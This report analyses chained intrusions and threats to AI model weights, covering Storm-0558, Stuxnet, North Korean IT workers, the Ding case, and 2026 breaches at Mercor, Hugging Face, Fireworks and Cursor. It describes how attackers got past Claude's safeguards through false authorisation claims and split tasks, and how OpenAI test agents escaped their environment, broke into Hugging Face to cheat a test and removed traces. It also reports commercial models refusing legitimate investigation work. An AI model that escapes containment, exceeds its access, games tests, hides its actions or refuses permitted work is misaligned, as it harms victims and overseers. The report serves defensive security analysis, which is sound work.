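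If the chance of discovery were the same every day, an average stay of 393 days would imply a daily chance of about 0.25 percent. At that rate, a thief who needed 100 days to copy a set of weights would escape detection about 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at the illustrative daily chance of 2 percent. The true daily chance could be even lower for quiet intruders, since the average excludes those who were never found. But moving terabytes of data should be easier to notice than a backdoor that is mostly idle.

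Discovery may not get rid of the intruder either. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed another copy of the backdoor after the victim began investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months away. In June 2023, Microsoft cancelled the stolen key Storm-0558 was using and almost immediately saw the group try phishing and other methods to get back into the same mailboxes.

### Intrusions that AI agents carry out

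The campaigns above took weeks or years. AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, have made some chained intrusions much faster.

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People still approved the major decisions. Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* reports that only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes invented credentials or mistook public data for secrets.

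The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming that the work was authorised security testing and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. The problem is the same as with separate ratings, because a safeguard that checks each request alone can allow every step of an intrusion that it would block if it checked the whole plan.

ARTEX, which an independent developer published in July 2026, made this kind of automation available to anyone. It is a framework for *penetration testing*, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, using whichever language model the user connects. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, an alert from November 2026, warns that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access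 in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a case in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a cloud store for passwords and keys.

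Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, which relies on existing testing tools. ARTEX shortens the time between steps and lets a small group pursue many routes at once, but a catalogue of attack vectors would not show either change.

Many ARTEX users don't work for a state. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telephone companies, and North Korean groups among the users, but its *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a group that is after money. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX. The FBI thinks the framework lets people with very little expertise run complex operations.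 A fast intrusion with many steps is therefore no longer good evidence that a state is behind it.

### What the ARTEX campaigns achieved

Between 10 and 14 October 2026, the Chinese group Storm-0940 ran an automated password spray against 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones, which shows that a fast attack can still fail. If each attempt had had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of success, about 15 should have worked. Either the chance was far smaller or, more likely, the attempts all failed for the same few reasons, in which case more attempts wouldn't have helped.

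The group got further by going through a trusted supplier. It had obtained the credentials of a cloud application belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. ConnectWise's customers had already given the application access to their Microsoft accounts, so the intruders could use that access without anyone's password. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), ARTEX accelerated the attack.

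The number of victims is unclear. According to the FBI alert, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' tenants. A version of the text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins to those tenants. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica. That is about 7 percent of the 2,250. iAfrica also reports that another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

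These low rates matter less to a spy who will accept any of 200 victims than to one who wants a particular developer's weights. The public evidence so far shows that automation lets attackers try many targets with little effort. There is much less evidence on their chance of getting through several independent layers of security at one well-defended company.

### Stage-by-stage defence when an intrusion takes three hours

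A kill chain gives a defender several chances to notice an intruder. Suppose, as an invented example, that an intrusion has seven stages of equal length and the defender has the same independent chance of noticing the intruder at the end of each. An alert helps only if the security team can shut the intruder out before he finishes.

| Length of intrusion | Time needed to shut the intruder out | Intruder succeeds, 20% chance of notice per stage | Intruder succeeds, 50% chance of notice per stage |
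|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 4 hours | 26% | 2% |
| Three hours | 1 hour | 41% | 6% |
| Three hours | 2 hours | 64% | 25% |
| Three hours | 4 hours | 100% | 100% |

The two columns for the chance of notice matter because automated attackers are noisy. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity, and its rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages stand out in network logs. Help Net Security quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that such tools "trade stealth for speed". In the example, a team that can respond within an hour does better against a noisy intruder who takes three hours than against a quiet one who takes three weeks. A team that needs four hours will respond too late to stop the noisy intruder, although it will know afterwards exactly what happened.

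Many companies' security teams don't work at night, so a four-hour response time is not unusually bad. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, reports that the FBI has launched a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against fast intrusions.

Protections that work without a human decision are as effective against fast attacks as against slow ones. A physical security key stops an intruder from logging in with a stolen password even when no staff are on duty. With a hardware limit on outgoing data, an intruder who reaches the weights in three hours still needs days or months to copy them out, which gives the defender back some of the time it lost. A choke point around the weights is therefore more useful against automated attackers than an extra alarm at an early stage.

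Defenders may not keep the advantage they get from noisy attacks, as the National Cyber Security Centre warns that later frameworks could be built for stealth. A state group could also combine the two approaches with existing tools, keeping quiet access for a year and using agents only for the last few steps, when detection no longer matters much. None of the public ARTEX cases clearly fits this pattern, but it would be a sensible way to use the tool.

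### What the stages are still good for

Supporters of the original kill chain can reply that Hutchins and colleagues designed it for repeated attempts by the same intruders. On this view, intruders who return after eviction are making their next attempt, and the defender should already know more than it did the first time.

Storm-0558's record partly supports this reply. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group had previously used more sophisticated covert networks. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption forced the group onto simpler servers, which investigators could identify more easily once they had found the intrusion. Google also linked at least one entity tied to the group to Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack on Google and other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. The group's routes changed, but its interest in login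 systems and the keys behind them lasted for more than a decade. A defender could have used that interest to decide what to guard, even without being able to predict the order of steps in the next attack.

Defenders can also use a single stage to decide what to look for, even if the intruder skipped all the others. CISA's staff imitated the email theft and concluded that Storm-0558 couldn't have opened any mail without creating a record. The State Department caught the group through these records, using an alert it had written from three years' experience of unusual access to its mailboxes. The alert worked even though the department didn't know a key had been stolen. A developer could write similar alerts for programs that read its weight files, whatever route an intruder took to reach them.

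This reply doesn't support the original claim of a fixed order, and it depends on the defender having the records. The State Department paid extra for a log that few, if any, of the other victims had, and Microsoft couldn't give those victims records it had never collected. Even with the log, the department's analysts had to take the alert seriously. It had given false alarms before, and they rated this one as only moderate, but they investigated it and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, a day after the first signs of trouble.

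## Intrusions that combine insiders, physical access and remote hacking

As far as investigators know, Storm-0558, Midnight Blizzard and Volt Typhoon operated entirely over the internet. Remote hacking alone isn't enough when the target has no outside connection, accepts logins only from nearby, or gives access only to people it has hired. Attackers have overcome each of these obstacles by combining hacking with an insider or physical access.

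### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It exploited four zero-days in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates that made parts of it look like legitimate software. But the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the worm inside on a USB drive or an engineer's laptop. The attackers also had to know how the plant had arranged its centrifuges, because the worm did damage only where it found matching equipment.

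Researchers in several countries analysed copies of the worm, so its code is unusually well documented. The security company Symantec traced the infections it observed to five organisations with a presence in Iran. This suggests that the attackers infected companies that dealt with the plant and relied on somebody to carry the worm into the plant, perhaps unknowingly.

The evidence for a recruited agent is much weaker. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk, citing unnamed intelligence sources, reported that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence had got into Natanz. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, named a Dutch engineer instead. Most accounts hold the United States and Israel responsible for the attack, but neither has officially admitted it.

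### Getting within range of a network

In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked a hired car at a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi logins. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation and expelled the men.

The team had come to get within range of the building's Wi-Fi. A US indictment from October 2018 alleges that the GRU sent such teams when remote hacking had failed to capture a login, or had captured one with too little access. It also describes a successful trip in 2016, when officers went to an anti-doping conference in Lausanne and used a hotel's Wi-Fi to compromise a Canadian official's laptop. Their colleagues then used his credentials to enter his organisation's network in Canada.

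The Dutch government published photographs of the equipment, the officers' passports and a taxi receipt for a ride from near a GRU building to a Moscow airport. Russia called the visit routine. There is strong evidence of what the officers were preparing to do, but because they were caught, nobody knows whether the operation would have worked.

In 2024 the security company Volexity described how intruders had got within range of a target's Wi-Fi without travelling there. Volexity began investigating the intrusion in February 2022 and attributes it to Fancy Bear, the group Pols studied. The target was an organisation that worked on Ukraine. The intruders had guessed valid passwords, but the organisation's internet services also required a second factor. Its office Wi-Fi accepted the same passwords alone, but only devices nearby could connect. So the intruders broke into the network of an organisation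 across the street, found a computer there that had both a cable connection and Wi-Fi, and used it to join the target's network.

Strictly speaking, this intrusion was chained but not blended, because every step was remote. An analyst who had ruled out attacks that need physical proximity because the attacker was in Russia would still have missed the route. Volexity investigated the case first-hand, but it did not name the victim, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

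### North Korean workers and their helpers

North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. The worker uses the false identity to get a company account, so he doesn't need to break in. A helper in the employer's country receives the company's laptop, keeps it running at home and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the connection appears to come from a domestic address.

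The helpers' role is the best documented because some have pleaded guilty. Christina Chapman, who hosted laptops at her home in Arizona, helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Most known cases are about wages, but American prosecutors allege that one worker took restricted technical data from a defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

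RAND's score of 3 for candidate placement at OC4 now looks low for ordinary remote jobs if a state is willing to apply to hundreds of companies. A job with access to a leading developer's weights is much harder to get, and nobody is known to have gotten one in any of these public cases.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, took AI secrets from Google with hardly any help. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his work on the software for Google's AI data centres gave him authorized access to confidential designs for its chips and systems. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. He copied the material into his own documents before uploading it, which helped him evade immediate detection. He was also secretly working with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

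Ding didn't need remote hackers because he already had access to the designs he took, and the files were small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only part of the information, as the main way to protect such know-how. Google had already restricted these designs to employees whose work concerned them, but Ding was one of those employees. Someone in his position who wanted terabytes of weights would have had more trouble getting them out, so hackers would have been more useful to them.

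In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge left the trade-secret verdict in place.

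On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort".

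The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned his company and four others connected to it.

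### How a foothold changes the next step

In Volexity's case, the intruders could not use a valid password to get onto the office Wi-Fi until they controlled a computer across the street. Suppose an attacker with the password has a 0.05 chance of getting control of a computer within range, and a 0.9 chance of logging in from there. Before he starts, this method has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of success, which would be a 1 on RAND's scale. Once he controls that computer, the chance is 0.9, which would be a 5, even though the password and the office Wi-Fi are the same as before.

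People with physical access can help a remote attacker even more. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An attacker abroad would need someone on site, such as a cleaner, to plug it in.

How much a recruited insider helps an attack depends on which step was limiting it. The table gives invented probabilities for three steps in stealing a developer's model weights. Each is the chance that the step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The engineer is an employee who already has access to the research cluster.

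| Step | Remote team alone | Engineer alone | Remote team and a cleaner | Remote team and the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get onto the internal network | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Log in to the research cluster | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Copy the weights out unnoticed | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three steps | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.324 |

The cleaner makes the first step much easier, but the team still has to get into the cluster, so the chance of theft stays low. The engineer can solve the access problem, and the team can help him get a huge file out, which is difficult for him alone. The engineer and the team together are about eight times as likely to succeed as the engineer alone.

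Combining methods helps an attacker only if the added method doesn't expose the ones already working. KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after a background check and four video interviews. Someone then tried to load malware onto his new work laptop, and the company's security team noticed and isolated the machine within about 25 minutes. If he had just done his job, he might have kept his access for months.

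### A criminal group with someone inside

A criminal group that recruits an insider combines the strengths of the outsiders and the insiders in OC3, but has no class of its own. In the example, the remote team and the engineer would succeed about a third of the time together, but less than 5 percent of the time each on their own. A developer that considers them only separately might reasonably conclude that its defences stop both kinds of OC3 attacker.

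RAND already lists bribery as a vector and gives it a 4 for OC3, so the experts did consider that a criminal group might buy help. But the score measures only the chance of obtaining useful cooperation, not how much easier the hackers' remaining steps become. If the remote team's chance of recruiting the engineer is 0.7, the middle of the range for a 4, its chance of theft by that route is 0.7 × 0.324, or about 0.23, which is still nearly ten times its chance without him.

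Recruitment may be harder than that in practice. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man. A bribe of that size would use up the whole budget that RAND allows an OC3 operation. One failed attempt is weak evidence about the success rate, though, because employees who accept bribes usually keep them secret.

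RAND's scoring also accounts for some of this danger. Each score describes the best attacker in the class, so the OC3 column already combines an insider's access with a gang's skills. In the table, taking the better of the remote team's and the engineer's figures at each step gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the same figures as for the two working together.

Adding a combined group would change the list of defences at SL3 only if it raised a vector's score above 1. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC3. An insider could help with some of these, for example by placing a receiver near the equipment for a side-channel attack, but the gang would still need people who could interpret the signals. The list of defences would probably change very little.

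SL3 also pools the defences against both kinds of attacker, so a developer at that level has an insider threat programme as well as protection against hackers. This is the best reply to the criticism, but it is not sufficient, because many defences don't work equally well against both. A limit on outgoing data that stops an engineer with no hacking skills may not stop a professional team, and the engineer can get past a login system that keeps the team out. A rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights is also weaker if the engineer makes the request and the hackers control a colleague's account.

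The gap therefore matters less for which defences a developer chooses than for how many an attacker has to defeat and how the developer tests them. When testers attack the two independent layers that RAND requires at SL3, the developer could give them an ordinary employee's access, a willing colleague and a remote team, and see whether each layer still holds. Testers who play only the hacker or only the insider will miss the weakness in the example.

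RAND also advises readers to pick the class that best fits the attacker they have in mind and adjust their protection where the attacker differs from that class. For a gang that has recruited an insider, this could mean keeping SL3 and adding a few measures from SL4, such as the 24-hour wait before changes to the code that controls access to the weights. The full SL4 benchmark is probably more than such a gang justifies, because it is meant for OC4 operations, which have far more staff, time and tools.

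### Checks that rely on each other

Companies often have separate teams for the network, the building and hiring. Each team can do its job properly and still rely on something the other two are supposed to guarantee.

| Defence | What it takes for granted | How that failed, or could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Office Wi-Fi that needs only a password | Whoever connects is physically nearby | The intruders used a neighbour's computer |
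| A check on where an employee logs in from | The laptop is with the employee | A helper kept it at home for a North Korean worker |
| A network with no internet connection | People bring in only clean equipment | Someone carried Stuxnet inside |
| Building entry records | The badge is with its owner | A colleague scanned Ding's badge |
| Approval by two people | Two accounts mean two honest people | A recruit works with hackers who control a colleague's account |

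Several checks can therefore fail for the same reason. Suppose an employer checks an applicant's identity, laptop delivery address and login locations, and each check would catch half of all impostors. If the checks were independent, only one impostor in eight would pass all three. But if the same impostors pass every check, because each has a well-prepared false identity and a helper at the matching address, half get through, as many as would pass a single check.

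The obvious remedy is to compare the teams' records, and Google already did some of this. According to the indictment, the company kept badge times, login addresses and authentication records in one database. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while his account logged in from another, the system alerted the security team. Ding asked a colleague to scan his badge in California while Ding was in China. The scan could have hidden his absence, but it could just as easily have triggered this alert if he logged in from China. The indictment doesn't say whether the alert went off.

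Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. On 8 December he told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if Ding were there.

On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as a Chinese company's chief executive at an investor conference. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of earlier uploads, and watched the camera footage that showed his colleague with the badge. Google already had the network records and the footage, but nobody examined them together until it learned about his other job. NDTV Profit reports that Ding had by then downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, less than two weeks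 before he left. A full search of his network history on 8 December would probably have revealed the theft before he downloaded the material.

OpenAI seems to have connected its evidence faster in 2026, in a case that has not yet gone to trial. Around 28 September, somebody hid an audio recorder in a conference room that OpenAI executives used. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the company found the recorder two days later, examined it, identified an employee it believed was responsible and went to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Investigators say they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer.

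He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government.

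## Chained intrusions at AI companies and their suppliers

Ding already worked at Google, and whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI had to get into the conference room. In 2026, intruders also reached AI companies from outside, through software and suppliers the companies trusted. Several victims published enough detail to trace the intrusions from one organisation to the next.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

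A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. Many developers run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version of their code, including the developers of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many language models. TeamPCP used Trivy to compromise LiteLLM, then published malicious versions of the library. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, used LiteLLM and was affected.

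The Trivy break-in happened in two stages, so some accounts date it to February and others to March. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, TeamPCP exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials. The group evidently still had a way in, because Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the start of the wider campaign to a second compromise of Trivy on 19 March.

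LiteLLM's build system then ran the compromised scanner. According to the official advisory, reprinted by Openwall (2026), this exposed the token that the project used to publish new releases. LiteLLM's developers called the scanner only the likely origin of the compromise, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious releases. According to Trend Micro's analysis of the code, the releases collected credentials for cloud services and company servers, tried to spread to other machines and left a backdoor.

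Accounts also differ on how long the releases were available. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* gives about 40 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reprints a record by the security company Snyk, gives about three hours, from an upload at 10:39 UTC to a quarantine at about 13:38. The longer figure is probably safer to use because it is based on recorded start and end times.

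Red Sky Alliance puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day, or about 425,000 in a typical three hours. Many of those downloads would have been older versions, because companies often keep using a fixed version. Codekeeper cites an estimate of more than 2,500 exposed organisations but adds that exposure doesn't prove a breach. A company could have installed the malicious release on a machine that held nothing useful to an attacker.

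Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and said it had begun an investigation. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. This is technically possible, since transferring that much in a week requires only about 6.6 megabytes per second, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and Mercor did not confirm the amount or contents of any stolen data. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ would have gained access, since a different group, TeamPCP, attacked LiteLLM. TeamPCP may have passed on credentials, or Lapsus$ may have got in by itself.

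Mercor would be unlikely to list a mistake in the build settings of another project's security scanner as a risk. *The many failures leading to the LiteLLM compromise* (Corbet, 2026) treats the case as evidence of how many such weak links software depends on. One of them was LiteLLM's publishing token, on which every victim who installed the bad release depended. If LiteLLM had kept that token out of reach of the process that ran the scanner, the attack could not have reached any of them by this route.

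Mercor couldn't build that barrier, but it could have waited before installing new releases. A one-day delay would have kept out a release that was available for three hours. But a company that delays every update also delays its security patches, and waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem first.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It didn't know who was behind the agents. Five days later, OpenAI said they were running on its models, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

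OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Hugging Face later inferred that the agents had worked out that its site might hold the solutions to the test and wanted to use them to cheat (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents got in with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that strangers upload, and the software that loaded them had two flaws. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) at first described both as ways to run code. According to Elastic, Hugging Face corrected this in a later technical timeline, which describes one flaw as only exposing files on the processing machine, including secrets, and the other as letting the agents run code there. The agents then gained more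 control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters.

The correction matters for modelling such routes because an attack graph from the early version of MulVAL would have omitted the flaw whose only effect was to expose files.

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. Tampering is probably a greater danger than theft for a site that gives most of its models away, because a doctored model could reach everyone who downloads it.

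Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Day in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Moving into the clusters and the network |
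| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code systems |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Taking data out, keeping access, removing traces |

The breakdown also explains why accounts of the intrusion's length differ. The recovered actions span four and a half days, including the agents' preparations elsewhere. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to the timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That duration fits the company's first description of movement "over a weekend".

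Most of the recovered actions failed, and an expert would have correctly rated a typical one as very unlikely to succeed. But if a step needs only one success and each try has an independent 1 percent chance, at least one of 300 tries will succeed about 95 percent of the time. Tries aren't always independent, as Storm-0940's 151,000 failed logins illustrate. An agent that can read an error message and try something else has a better chance than one that keeps guessing passwords.

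Neither flaw in the dataset software looks very serious if the machine running it is isolated, but this machine held secrets and gave the agents a way to get further credentials. Hugging Face fixed both flaws. Processing strangers' files on isolated machines without useful credentials would also protect it from the next flaw in the same software, and is probably the single barrier that would have done most to contain the damage. OpenAI was responsible for the test environment, which would have stopped the intrusion even earlier if it had contained the agents.

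Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower. The first commercial AI models its team used to analyse the attack refused to process the intruder's commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. A company that only starts looking for a suitable model during a fast intrusion will lose time it needs to respond.

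### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and helps them train their own versions, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, intruders used its internal credentials to reach secrets that it stored for some customers. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the second began on 23 October, when hackers attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they used that access to reach the machines and run a job of their own.

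Both Fireworks breaches gave intruders a way to reach customers' data, but they may not belong to one chained intrusion. Fireworks linked the first to a criminal group but, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), did not say who was responsible for the second. By contrast, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes a single attack in two phases. The breaches form a chain only if something from the first made the second possible, and nobody has publicly shown that it did.

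The second breach was a chained intrusion even on its own, because it began at the cloud company. Access to research machines can look less urgent than access to systems customers use. A barrier between those machines and customer data would have greatly limited the harm. Fireworks has since moved some of its training work to an isolated environment.

### Whether the intruders took model weights

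Fireworks said in its first notice, on 9 October, that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models. In November it revised this, saying it had discovered "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

杨 and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, take this to include model weights. Intruders therefore likely got access to some customers' weights. The word "impact" doesn't show whether they copied a complete, usable set. "Incomplete" could mean that training hadn't finished or that only part of a file was there.

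Nothing in the public accounts suggests that these were a leading developer's guarded weights. Fireworks mostly works with open models, which anyone can download, so a customer's only secret may be the changes from further training. Developers can often store these changes in a file much smaller than the model. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for years might let such a file through in an afternoon.

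The intruders probably weren't looking for weights. Fireworks described its case as *LLMjacking*, in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays for the use. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Some of the groups involved specialise in breaking in and then hand over to others who sell the access, so the people who first break into a company may not be the ones who decide what to do there.

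### From Fireworks to Cursor's users

The Fireworks breaches also gave the attacker a way into Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage area the two companies used for sharing data. The files there were mostly records of coding sessions from 2025, but some of the records contained working credentials, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and steal more credentials.

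Cursor noticed, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. But the attacker already had another credential that could publish to Cursor's extension marketplace, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains. On 29 October, the attacker used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's statement that the attacker put the copy directly on the cache that serves the marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

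Up to 5,000 people received the tampered Claude Code extension. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to their computers, but a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

A read-only key to old records would get a low severity score on almost any scale. This key was valuable because the records contained credentials, which allowed someone who could read one company's files to publish software to another company's users. If Cursor had removed the credentials before sharing the records, an attacker using this route could only have read what was in the storage area.

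Cursor and the Trivy team both replaced credentials after a break-in but missed at least one way back in. Even a company with a 95 percent chance of finding each stolen credential has only about a 36 percent chance of finding all of them if intruders took 20, and the intruders need only one that still works. Credentials that expire within hours would help, because they stop working even if nobody revokes them.

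### The public record of weight theft

None of these intrusions is known to have taken a leading developer's guarded weights, and Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case by December 2025. Weights have leaked before, though, and RAND's 2024 report cites leaks. The main public cases look like this:

| Year | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An image model from NovelAI, a small company | Intruders broke into its code repositories |
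| 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | Meta shared it with approved researchers, and somebody posted it publicly |
| 2024 | A compressed version of an older Mistral model | An employee of an early customer posted it |
| 2026 | Possibly some of Fireworks' customers' incomplete models | Intruders breached Fireworks |

The record therefore depends on what counts as theft. Someone who reposts weights they received legitimately violates the terms of access without breaking into any system. The NovelAI case is closer to what security teams fear, although NovelAI was a small company without the protection that a leading developer now needs.

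The LLaMA and Mistral leaks also had short routes, since each needed only one person who already had a copy and no chain of weaknesses. The long chains of 2026 mostly gave intruders credentials, customer records and access to other companies. Public incidents therefore show that weights can leak and that intruders can move through several AI companies in sequence, but they include no confirmed case of a long chain reaching a leading developer's weights.

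### What undisclosed incidents do to the evidence

Thefts could also have happened without becoming public. If there have been *n* thefts, and each has an independent chance *q* of becoming public, then

P(no public case) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each theft has a 50 percent chance (*q*) of becoming public, the chance that five thefts would all stay secret is only about 3 percent. If *q* is 10 percent, that chance is about 59 percent. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that there haven't been many conspicuous thefts, but it is poor evidence against a few quiet ones. For state attackers, *q* may be closer to 10 percent, since RAND's experts knew of many secret operations.

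Some crimes are also harder to hide than others. LLMjacking produces an enormous bill, and extortionists announce themselves because they want money. But a thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place and may never sell or publish the copy, so the developer could go on using its model without noticing the theft. This difference in visibility would make criminals look more important in the public record, relative to spies, than they really are.

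The law also affects what becomes public. Uber kept some of its drivers' data at Fireworks, where intruders stole the drivers' licence details. American states require companies to tell people about that kind of loss. From the resulting filings, da Costa, in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*, counts at least 7,870 affected residents in three states. A developer that loses weights containing no personal data often has no similar duty to tell the public, and its investors and customers give it reasons not to.

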